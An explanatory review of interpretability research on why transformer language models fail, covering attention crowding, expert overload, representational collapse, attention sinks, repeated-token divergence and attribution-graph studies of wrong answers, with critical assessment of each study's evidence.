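One direction is enough to separate two names but not a longer list. When the researchers varied a single direction on the list task, the name mover head attended to the first or last object and skipped most of those in between. They then varied the three strongest directions together, trying 21 values for each, and recorded which object the head attended to most at each setting. With short lists, every object had its own region in this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank with each added object and began to fragment at around nine or ten objects.

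The researchers also set the three signals to a region that corresponded to the right answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model with four.

This is good evidence that the channel helps select an object, but it doesn't show whether the original errors came from crowding, because the intervention replaces the signal with the position of the right answer and doesn't reduce the load. Some of the errors probably had another cause. With three objects, the channel has plenty of room, yet the unmodified model was wrong 36% of the time, and setting the signal correctly removed more than half of these errors. In those cases, earlier components seem to write the wrong position into the channel. Merullo and colleagues themselves suspect that GPT-2 can't make full use of the space that it has learned to represent.

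Crowding is a better explanation for the longer lists, where the regions break up and even the correct signal helps less. But longer lists also mean longer prompts, more objects to compare and a smaller chance of guessing correctly. A more decisive experiment would keep the prompt the same length while changing how many objects the channel has to distinguish. Another would spread the positions over more directions and check whether accuracy on long lists improves.

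Larger models also get worse as the list grows, but more slowly. Pythia 6.9B did well with up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues found a similar inhibition channel in Pythia 160M, but they didn't look for one in the larger models and left open whether those models solve the task in the same way.

### Overloaded experts

Researchers can count the load directly in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single MLP block in a layer with several, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores. This lets the model have many more parameters without using all of them for every token.

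Some of these models, such as Google's Switch Transformer from 2021, limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. The limit is an equal share of the tokens multiplied by a capacity factor. With 1,000 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, it is

$$\frac{1000}{8} \times 1.25 = 156.25$$

which rounds down to 156. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, that expert processes 156 and drops 144. The dropped tokens stay in the text, but they skip the expert and continue with their residual stream unchanged at that step.

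The layer as a whole has enough room for every token in this example. If the other 700 tokens are spread evenly over the remaining seven experts, each receives 100 and has 56 places left, so 392 places stay empty while 144 tokens go unprocessed. Raising the capacity factor to 2.4 would let the busy expert take all 300 of its tokens, but every expert would then reserve 300 places, and 1,400 of the 2,400 would be empty.

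Many newer models avoid dropping tokens by removing the fixed limit on how many each expert can take. Software such as MegaBlocks can process groups of different sizes efficiently, so one expert can take 300 tokens and another 100 without reserving empty places. An uneven load still wastes time when the experts run on different chips, because the others wait for the busiest one. Developers therefore also train the router to spread the tokens more evenly, usually by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. This penalty introduces an error signal unrelated to predicting the next token.

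DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, balances the load across its experts mainly with an adjustable bias for each one. During training, an expert's bias goes down when it has received too many tokens and up when it has received too few. Suppose a token scores 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B, and only one place is left to fill. If A is overloaded and its bias has dropped to −0.03, its adjusted score is 0.59 and the token goes to B. The bias affects only which expert is chosen. The weight given to B's output still depends on the original scores, so the model can even out the load with little distortion of its output. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use.

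An expert processes each token separately, so 300 tokens don't interfere with each other the way 16 features in one vector can. Token counts can show which experts receive too many tokens, but an expert that receives only ten could still fail to separate the features within each of them.

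## What goes wrong at the first and last positions of the input?

A language model predicts the next token from a single vector, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. The output matrix turns each position's vector into a separate prediction, and training compares that prediction with the token that follows. Because a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, only the last one has access to the whole prompt. It can gather information from earlier positions at every layer, but everything the next token depends on must be in its own vector after the last layer. When the model generates a longer answer, each new token becomes the last position and can gather different information.

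Getting the right information into the vector through attention is harder than fitting it there. In Llama 3 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, usually stored in 16 bits each, for a total of 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in principle encode a text of more than 3,800 tokens.

### Representational collapse

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a prompt and the same prompt with its last token repeated once more can lead to almost the same final vector. As the prompts get longer, their final vectors become arbitrarily close, which the paper calls representational collapse.

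The cause is averaging. Suppose a feature is 1 at the last token and 0 at all the others, and a head at the last position attends evenly to all $n$ tokens of the prompt. The head's output for this feature is then $1/n$. Repeating the last token changes it to $2/(n+1)$.

| Tokens in the first prompt | Last token once | Last token twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
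| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The model adds this output to the last token's own vector, where the feature is already 1. At 1,000 tokens, the two sums are 1.001 and 1.002. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so both sums round to 1. Developers often run models at even lower precision to save time and memory, which makes the two sums round to the same value at shorter lengths.

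The proof assumes that all vectors stay within a fixed size and that the effect of the position encodings fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues concede that the second assumption doesn't always hold for rotary encodings, which most current models use. But in an untrained one-layer model, the vectors converged with all four kinds of encoding they tried. The two prompts must also end in the same token, because otherwise the residual connection would keep their final vectors apart.

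Real heads don't attend evenly, which can delay the collapse. If the repeated token's attention score is 10 points above the others, the softmax gives it about 22,000 times the weight of each other token, and the difference at 1,000 tokens is 0.021 instead of 0.001. A long enough prompt cancels any such advantage, but the theorem doesn't give that length for a trained model.

Barbero and colleagues therefore measured the final vectors in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the 1s in a string of 1s. Once the string had about 50 digits, adding another 1 barely changed the final vector at the precision of the model's number format. With random digits, the vectors converged more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

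### Over-squashing and position bias

The same researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a string of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. It also did better when they hinted that the answer might not be a one, and when they replaced the ones with alternating ones and zeros.

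Representational collapse doesn't directly explain this failure, since the theorem is about an extra copy of a token and not about a different digit. The question also came after the string, so the zero wasn't in the last position and its information had to travel there. Barbero and colleagues explain the failure with a second result, on over-squashing. It limits how strongly the final vector $y_n$ can respond to a small change in the input $x_i$ at position $i$:

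$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } n} \;\; \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar\alpha$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\bar\alpha$ is the weight of one step. A step's weight is the attention weight, rescaled by a constant that stands in for layer normalisation, plus 1 if the step stays at the same position. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they change with the input.

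The sum favours early tokens because they have more routes, the same abundance that misled attention rollout. In a model with $L$ layers, the number of routes is

$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

The table shows the routes for two layers and five tokens. The last row assumes uniform attention and, like attention rollout, gives half the weight to a position's own vector.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
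|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to the last position | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the final vector | 21% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 36% |

After 20 layers, the first token's share would be 99%. Barbero and colleagues prove that a model would respond only to the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers. They add that many mechanisms prevent this in practice.

An upper bound can rule out influence but can't show that it exists. The formula allows early tokens to affect the final vector more than late ones, but it doesn't show that they do. It also doesn't force the last token's influence towards zero, because the residual connection gives every step of that token's only route a weight of at least 1.

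The route count might still help explain why language models often retrieve facts more reliably from the beginning or end of a long text than from the middle. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage at the beginning to the number of routes, and the advantage at the end to a learned preference for recent tokens. Two papers from 2026, Chowdhury's *Lost in the Middle at Birth* and one by Herasimchyk and colleagues, propose theories that don't rely on a learned preference. Jin and colleagues summarise both theories as showing that causal masking and residual connections alone often produce U-shaped influence profiles, and they report that Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory matches influence measured in pretrained models.

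The five-token example has this shape without any training. The last token's 36% comes mostly from the residual connection, and the first token's 21% from its many routes. But the token next to the end has the smallest share, so in this simple setting the residual connection raises the share of only the final token. Something else, such as learned attention, would have to explain why facts a few sentences before the end are easier to find. The shape also depends on how much each layer adds. After 20 layers, the last token's share is 0.004% if its own vector has half the weight at each layer, and about 19% if it has nine tenths.

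Jin and colleagues replaced words and measured the effects, which were only weakly related to position. The correlation between a word's effect and its closeness to the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.12 across datasets. They had originally expected effective resistance, another score that combines all routes, to predict these effects. When they gave every connection in the network the same strength, the effective resistance scores ranked the words almost exactly as before, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in the two models they checked. The ranking therefore depended very little on what the model had attended to.

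Jin and colleagues' single-route score ranked the answer word first among 12 tested words in 55 of 64 Wikipedia questions for a Qwen3 model and 60 of 64 for a Llama model. A word in the middle of a paragraph can evidently reach the last position through one strong connection, even if it has few routes. These results don't refute the theories of position bias, which describe sensitivity to small changes. When Jin and colleagues measured that sensitivity, rollout did as well as their own score or better in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They also used short prompts and only Wikipedia questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results don't show what goes wrong in long texts.

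### Wrong counts in short lists

Representational collapse would make exact counting impossible for long enough runs, because a model can't give different answers to prompts with identical final vectors. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to count or add up ones, its errors grew quickly with length. Its most common answer by far was 100, which suggests it was estimating. Attention is also poorly suited to computing totals because it takes averages. Without causal masking and position encodings, a transformer would produce the same vectors for "10" and "1100", which contain the same proportion of ones.

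But models also miscount lists that are far too short for collapse. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in each of two lists of ten space-separated words. In one list all ten words were "apple", and in the other the fifth was "banana". The table also shows how evenly the last position spread its attention over the list, measured as entropy and averaged over all layers.

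| Model | Ten apples: answer | Entropy | Nine apples: answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 2.17 | 8 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 2.14 | 8 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 2.05 | 6 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 2.04 | 10 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 2.13 | 8 | 2.12 |

Venkatesh tested whether the repeated words had made attention collapse onto a few of them, as happens with an attention sink. A sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention whatever its content. In all five models, the start-of-text token received the most attention at every layer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Attention to the rest of the list was similarly even in every case, so Venkatesh considers the sink explanation ruled out.

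That conclusion goes a little too far. Every model miscounted the list with the banana, and the first three also miscounted the ten apples, so for those three the table compares two failures. The two larger Qwen models are a better comparison because they counted the ten apples correctly and miscounted the list with the banana, at nearly the same entropy. The measurement also leaves out the first token and averages over heads and layers, so it could miss a change in a single head or in the sink itself.

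Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the right count but fail to output it. In Llama 3.2 1B, a linear probe on the last position's vector predicted the number of repeated words almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding. However, the probe's data were 13 prompts with 3 to 15 identical words, so a longer list always meant a longer prompt, and the probe could have picked up the prompt's length instead of the count. Lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would separate the two. The list with the banana is of this kind, and all five models got it wrong.

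The wrong answer appeared late in the model. Using the logit lens, Venkatesh found that an MLP block seven eighths of the way through Llama 3.2 1B changed the leading number from 12 to 8. In the other two models that miscounted ten apples, the leading number last changed at 86% and 93% of the depth. Venkatesh describes this as a block overwriting a correctly encoded count. In the 1B model, though, the leading number before the block was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words, so that number didn't track the count either.

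Removing the block did not correct the 1B model's answers. The model still answered 8 for ten words, and its answer for twelve words went from 8 to 16. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with an average gave correct answers for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15. The block contributes to the error but can't be its only cause.

Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words was enough to make the 3B model count correctly. Barbero and colleagues had also found that commas help, because they kept the final vectors of long strings distinct. In Venkatesh's short lists, the separators instead reversed the effect of the late MLP block, which then pushed the output towards the right answer. Separators can therefore correct two different faults, so an improvement after adding them doesn't show which fault was present.

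### Why the first position attracts attention

Attention sinks arise partly because the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one. Even when nothing in the text is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the excess can go to the first position. This has little effect on the head's output if the value vector there is small. Suppose the head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 2. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.045, and the other contributes one of length 0.2, more than four times as long. Ranking the tokens by attention weight would put their contributions in the wrong order, and a concentration measure based on these weights would mostly describe the sink.

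Most sinks come with massive activations, which are single numbers in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest. A common definition requires an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector.

The need for a sink doesn't explain why it forms at the first position. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's value vector unchanged. At later positions, heads average many value vectors, whose differences partly cancel. For example, the average of 100 independent vectors varies only a tenth as much as a single one. When Li and colleagues fed random tokens to Llama 2 7B, the head outputs did vary far more from text to text at the first position than at later ones.

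A few neurons in an early MLP block then turn this difference into a massive activation. One of them, number 7890, responds strongly to the first token and writes mainly to a few entries of that token's vector, in particular entry 2533. After normalisation, entry 2533 is about 260 times the average size, so the first token's key points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. In many heads, the queries at almost every position match that direction, so those heads attend to the first token.

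To test this account, Li and colleagues prevented a token further along in the text from attending to any earlier one. It became a new sink. In a second test, they left the mask alone and pushed a token's head output $o$ away from the average output $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Larger values of $\lambda$ also turned the token into a sink, while multiplying the whole vector $o$ by $\lambda$ did not. They conclude that high variance triggers a sink. But multiplying the whole vector enlarges both the same difference and the average, so the direction of the result seems to matter as well as its distance from $\mu$.

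The first position is an unusual bottleneck because the model depends on the attention sink there but hardly uses the first token's meaning. This is why silencing five neurons that respond to the start-of-text marker severely hurt Llama 3's performance on every test.

### When repeated words look like a first word

Some language models drift into unrelated text when they have to repeat one word many times. In some cases, that text came from their training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attribute this repeated-token divergence to an error in the mechanism that identifies the first token.

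In Llama 2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend from each token to other tokens rather than to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from that of later tokens, which marks it as first. Neurons in the next layer respond to this difference and produce the massive activation. Yona and colleagues identified neuron 7890 as one of these neurons the year before Li and colleagues described its role.

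In a long run of the same word, the mark appears where it shouldn't. The heads at each position attend almost entirely to copies of that word. Averaging a thousand copies of one value vector gives the same vector back, so the output looks as if the word stood alone. Yona and colleagues prove that if a fixed opening precedes the run, the last vector approaches the one the word has on its own as the run grows. The proof relies on the same dilution as representational collapse, because the opening's share of the attention shrinks towards zero.

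The neurons then respond to the repeated words as they would to a first token. These words develop massive activations, and later heads treat them as sinks. Li and colleagues' account predicts the same result, because identical vectors have no differences for averaging to reduce.

To check that the neurons were responsible for the unusually large vectors, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero. The vectors shrank at both the first token and the repeated tokens. The researchers also found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

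Removing these neurons altogether would be a poor repair because the model needs the sink at the first position. Yona and colleagues instead left each neuron's value at the first token unchanged. At every later position, they replaced it with the neuron's value at the second token, where no sink normally forms. In their examples, the repaired models no longer drifted into unrelated text. On five standard benchmarks, scores for Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. They call these changes negligible, although Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on every benchmark.

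This is one of the better-supported explanations of a specific failure, because the repair acts on a component identified in advance from the mechanism and leaves most other abilities intact. However, some steps in the explanation are better tested than others. The measurements establish that the neurons cause the large vectors, but the evidence that repairing them restores normal behaviour consists of examples. The account of the first attention layer applies only to Llama 2, where repeating some words produced no sinks. It is also unclear why a misplaced sink should lead a model to reproduce its training data.

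Venkatesh found that sinks don't explain miscounting in ten-word lists. This is compatible with this account, because the false marks appear in much longer runs.

### Do newer models still have sinks?

Massive activations remain common. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and report that 20 had massive activations by the definition above. Each model's largest activation ranged from about 120 in a small Qwen3.5 model to almost 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

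The count of 20 may be slightly too high. The definition requires a ratio above 1,000 between the largest activation and the median for the same token, but the count includes two models with lower ratios at the representative locations the study lists. The ratio is 59 in Gemma 2 2B (2,992 to 50.5) and 742 in Qwen3.5 27B.

Of the four models that didn't meet it, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a very large peak of 7,968, but the other values in the same vector were too large to give the required ratio. The other three were Qwen3.5 models, whose activations were much smaller overall. Qwen3.5 combines gated attention with linear attention, and either could make sinks less necessary. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, which can bring the output close to zero without attention having to go to a particular token. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a running summary of the text, so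 the weights don't have to add up to one.

The comparison can't show that these designs are the reason, because Qwen3.5 differs from earlier Qwen models in more than its attention. Chen and colleagues make no claim about causes. They measured activations rather than attention, and a model could have sinks without activations large enough to meet the definition.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 152-million-parameter models they trained. One version replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each position separately. Another kept the softmax but normalised the output of each head, so that the first token no longer stood out. Both changes greatly reduced attention to the first position. The sigmoid model learned more slowly and predicted text less well than the standard model. The normalised one did slightly better, with a loss of 2.742 compared with 2.781, averaged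 over four training runs.

A model of this size can therefore predict text well without a strong sink. Li and colleagues have yet to confirm this in models with billions of parameters. If their explanation of repeated-token divergence is right, the normalised version should also be less prone to it, because a long run of one word would no longer produce the unusual head output that the neurons respond to.

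## Do wrong answers come from more concentrated flow?

If errors arise because too much information has to pass through one place, the attribution graphs of wrong answers should be more concentrated than those of right ones. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, a preprint from May 2026, reports this pattern when a model answers questions using retrieved documents. Three other studies that used attribution graphs to examine failures give the idea little support.

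### Graphs of right and wrong answers

The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three collections in which most answers require facts from several passages. The researchers retrieved a fixed amount of text for each question and had Llama 3 8B Instruct reason step by step before answering. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. For each collection, the researchers built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers, with one node for each token's state at each layer. They compared the graphs of the two groups on six measures.

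| Measure | What it describes | Right answers, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Steps in the longest directed route | Longer |
| Average degree | Connections per node | Higher |
| Density | Share of all possible connections that exist | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups with no connections | Lower |
| Merging triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes feed the other one | Higher |
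| Maximum PageRank | Score of the most central node | Lower |

The paper presents these differences only in charts, without effect sizes or statistical tests, so one can't tell how much the two groups overlap.

Maximum PageRank is the only one of the six that measures concentration across the whole graph, and the paper doesn't report which nodes had the highest scores. If the top node was often the answer itself, as in the earlier PageRank example, the maximum is weak evidence about how the model reached the answer. Merging triads measure local concentration, and right answers had more of them. The paper's discussion describes these triads as one node sending information to several others, which is the opposite of its own definition. Under that definition, right answers involved more local combining of information, even though no single node dominated the graph.

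The size of the graph could also explain part of the result. PageRank scores add up to 1, so the average score is 0.01 in a graph of 100 nodes and 0.005 in a graph of 200. If right answers came with longer written reasoning, their graphs would tend to have longer paths and a lower maximum PageRank even if the model processed the information in the same way. Retrieving a fixed amount of text controls for only part of the length, and the paper describes no control for the rest. Size is a less likely explanation for the higher density. If the average degree stays at 6, density falls from 3% to 1.5% when the number of nodes doubles from 100 to 200. So if the graphs of right answers were larger, the number of connections must have grown much faster than the number of nodes.

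The model also answered each question only once, so its right and wrong answers come from different questions. The graphs may differ just because hard questions differ from easy ones. It would be better to sample several answers to the same question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones.

The graphs do carry information about whether an answer is correct. The researchers trained a classifier on half of each collection's graphs and tested it on the other half. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% better than that of the model's own "Yes" or "No" judgement of its answer. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the model's judgement had not, so a classifier trained on other internal signals might do as well. The classifier also used the type of each node and the weight of each connection, so its success doesn't show that maximum PageRank was useful.

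### Reweighting attention

The researchers looked more closely at 667 MuSiQue questions whose retrieved text was designed to mix useful and irrelevant passages. When the model answered correctly, more attribution flowed among the words of the question, especially in the first eight layers. When it answered incorrectly, more flowed from the question to the parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. The researchers concluded that the model went wrong by relying on passages that superficially resembled the question.

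They then changed the attention weights while the model was answering. In early layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated tokens by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. One question was which character the singer of "May We All" plays in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model got only as far as the singer, Tim McGraw, while the modified one named the character, James Canter.

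This suggests that the balance between question and documents affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that concentration caused the errors. The researchers changed where attention went but didn't measure the concentration of the graphs again afterwards. The change could even have made the flow more concentrated. Suppose a question token gives 0.4 of its attention to another question token and 0.1 to each of six document tokens. After the reweighting, these values are 0.6 and 0.05, and the effective number of sources falls from 4.5 to 2.2. If the answer improved in this case, it would have done so even though attention became more concentrated.

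A direct test would vary the concentration while keeping the balance between question and documents fixed. The study also lacks a control that reweights arbitrary groups of tokens by the same factors, and the researchers seem to have found the pattern and tested the remedy on the same 667 questions.

The paper also doesn't make entirely clear what the remedy changed. It literally describes strengthening attention from question tokens to generated tokens in later layers, but question tokens come first and can't attend to anything after them. If the paper's arrows instead show the direction of information flow, this change makes sense, but then the change to the retrieved text reduces the information that text receives rather than the information it contributes.

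### Errors in single reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) examined single steps of written reasoning instead of final answers. They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph at the last token of each step. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from summary statistics of the graphs, a method they call Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

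The main measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random right one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The classifier reached 92.47 on arithmetic, 75.87 on Boolean expressions and 70.17 on GSM8K. The best of the other methods reached 76.45, 58.81 and 62.55. Unlike the study of retrieved documents, this one included classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations. Those classifiers scored only between 52 and 57.

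Even the arithmetic score would be hard to use in practice because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would find 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. The Boolean result is reported to two decimals but is less precise than that, because only 0.2% of those steps were wrong, which leaves about 50 errors in the test set.

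If wrong steps generally had more concentrated graphs, a classifier trained on one task should recognise errors in the others. Mostly it didn't:

| Training task | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Classifiers trained on Boolean expressions and tested on GSM8K, or the reverse, scored below 50. The patterns that marked an error in one task were slightly more typical of right steps in the other. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that errors come from concentrated flow, although a classifier may miss a weak general sign if its training task has a stronger specific one. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay within the wider spread of the right ones, so they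 didn't form a separate type of graph.

They also removed one group of statistics at a time to see which the classifier needed for arithmetic. AUROC fell only from 92.47 to 90.89 without the topological group, which includes density, betweenness and path lengths. It fell to 89.62 without the general statistics, such as graph size and next-token probability, and to 88.31 without the statistics on the activity and influence of single nodes.

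Removing one group can understate its importance, as ablating one component can, because the remaining groups may hold the same information. Here they partly do, because the researchers pruned each graph to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. The number of remaining nodes therefore measures concentration, like the 80% counts described earlier. Pruning also leaves concentrated graphs smaller, which limits their path lengths. So the small drop doesn't rule out a role for concentration, but the results don't demonstrate one.

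### Length, pruning and transcoder error

Much of the classifier's success must come from something other than the mistake itself. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the wrong one, AUROC was still 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean expressions. On GSM8K it was 70.32, almost the same as after the step. The model may already have been heading for the wrong calculation, or the graph may only reflect that the next step is difficult.

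Steps are harder in longer expressions. The model got 94.83% of arithmetic expressions right with three operators and 52.8% with ten, so wrong steps come disproportionately from longer prompts. The classifier still outperformed other methods when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, which suggests that it does more than recognise long expressions.

But steps within one solution also have different amounts of text before them. The researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number counts as right. A wrong step is therefore always the last one they kept. If errors tend to come earlier or later in a solution than right steps do, the classifier could learn to detect a step's position.

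The length of the text also affects what the graph contains. Each transcoder has 128 active features per token, or 4,096 per token across the model's 32 layers. The researchers limited every graph to 4,096 feature nodes, so a graph includes at most 1% of the active features for a text of 100 tokens and at most 0.5% for 200 tokens. Two graphs can therefore differ in density or path length because the limit removed more from one of them. Comparing steps with the same number of preceding tokens would remove this problem.

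Transcoder error could also contribute to the differences, since the statistics include how much influence passed through the graph's error terms. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on general web text. If the transcoders imitate the MLP blocks less accurately on unusual expressions, and the model also makes more mistakes on those expressions, the classifier could do well by recognising poor imitation. Training the transcoders further on chat conversations changed AUROC by less than two points on every task, so the results don't depend much on the training text. However, this check doesn't separate the transcoders' errors from the model's.

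### A multiplication that came too early

In one case, Zhao and colleagues corrected an error by changing a single feature. The model was asked to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)). It first computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation late in the model. The researchers traced the activation to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the error, it computed 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the right answer.

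In another case, the model was given (-(5+(4\*9))). It correctly reached 41 but then computed −1 − 41 = −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to compute −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

Zhao and colleagues describe these repairs as evidence that the structural signatures they found help cause errors. The repairs show that a multiplication feature influenced what the model wrote next. But the researchers chose the features by their meaning, and neither repair tested whether the graph's density, path lengths or concentration mattered. The suppressed feature was in the last layer, so turning it off may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely at that point. Two successful examples also don't show how often such repairs work, or whether suppressing another strongly active feature would have helped too.

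### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided transcoder error in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* by not using transcoders. They looked for the first wrong token in each failed answer and a replacement that would lead the model towards a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input words and the model's internal states, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP. The failures came from small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, maths, programming and agent tasks. Depending on the test, only 17% to 41% of failures had a clear enough pair of tokens, so the results leave out errors that build up gradually.

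The most common pattern was that a relevant input word had too little influence. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was asked to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style without using commas, but wrote one after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction counted almost nothing against the comma in this model, but clearly counted against it in the 4-billion-parameter model. An ignored instruction doesn't imply concentrated flow, because the remaining influence could come from one other word or from many.

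Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated the attribution was in 60 failures. The ten highest-scoring tokens (words or word fragments) held 52% of it with their method and 44% with plain gradients. This difference is due entirely to the choice of method. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens made the model drop its wrong choice in all 60 cases, so those errors depended on very few tokens. But the study had no right answers for comparison, and a right answer can also depend on few tokens, as "Paris" may depend almost entirely on "France" and "capital".

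The same problem affects a maths failure in which the attribution came overwhelmingly from the start-of-text token and hardly at all from the written reasoning. This looks extremely concentrated on a graph, but that token is an attention sink, so it also receives much of the attention when the model is right.

The researchers looked for recurring structures in 57 failures in instruction following, maths and programming. They examined detailed graphs of the 23 failures that input attribution had not explained. They first grouped these by how the preference for the wrong token grew from layer to layer, which gave groups of 13, 7 and 3. They then grouped them by where the preference came from, such as the start token or other words, and this grouping matched the first no better than chance. The failures did not fall into separable types, although with only 23 graphs the researchers could have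 found only fairly obvious ones.

The layers where the sources of influence changed most were more consistent, usually falling among the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers. Tan and colleagues recommend concentrating repairs there, but this is premature because the largest absolute changes would tend to come late in any run, whether the answer was right or wrong. Total attribution at the last position grew from an average of 0.66 at the input to 18.85 in the last layer, so a 10% change amounts to 0.07 at the start and 1.9 at the end.

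### A hub that appears in right answers

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes concentrated flow in cases that Qwen3 models handled correctly, the only cases for which the researchers built attribution graphs. The models ran with mem0, a program that stores facts from earlier conversations. Mem0 calls the model once to extract facts (Write), once to decide whether to add, change or delete a stored fact (Manage), and once to answer a question from the stored facts (Read).

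In the 8-billion-parameter model, the Write and Read graphs converged on a hub of about ten features near layer 34 of 36. The hub appeared in 45 of 60 held-out Write graphs. Ablating it during Read lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature in the same layer. The smallest model had no such hub, and its most prominent Write and Read features had no detectable effect on those operations. The hub and features with a detectable effect both first appeared at 4 billion parameters.

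Mao and colleagues then changed all the Write and Read features that together held 80% of the attribution, a larger set than the hub. The table shows the share of facts the system recalled.

| Model size (parameters) | Intact | Features set to zero | Features amplified fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.540 | 0.536 | 0.218 |
| 4 billion | 0.838 | 0.794 | 0.218 |
| 8 billion | 0.900 | 0.240 | 0.932 |
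| 14 billion | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.794 |

Changing random features moved recall by less than one percentage point, so the drop from 0.900 to 0.240 shows that the 8-billion-parameter model depended on the selected features as a group. They aren't necessarily a bottleneck for memory alone, because the hub also appears in the model without any memory instructions, where it seems to help the model use whatever text it has been given.

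In the largest model, recall rose when the same kind of features were set to zero. Mao and colleagues think that larger models spread the work over more features, and some of their measurements support this. When they ablated 100 Write features instead of 10, the effect on the model's next token grew from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion-parameter model but only from 0.697 to 0.721 in the 4-billion-parameter one. A wider spread could explain a smaller drop in recall, but not a rise. The rise suggests that the features were interfering with recall, or that other features worked better without them. High attribution therefore marked a real dependence in one model but not in another of the same family.

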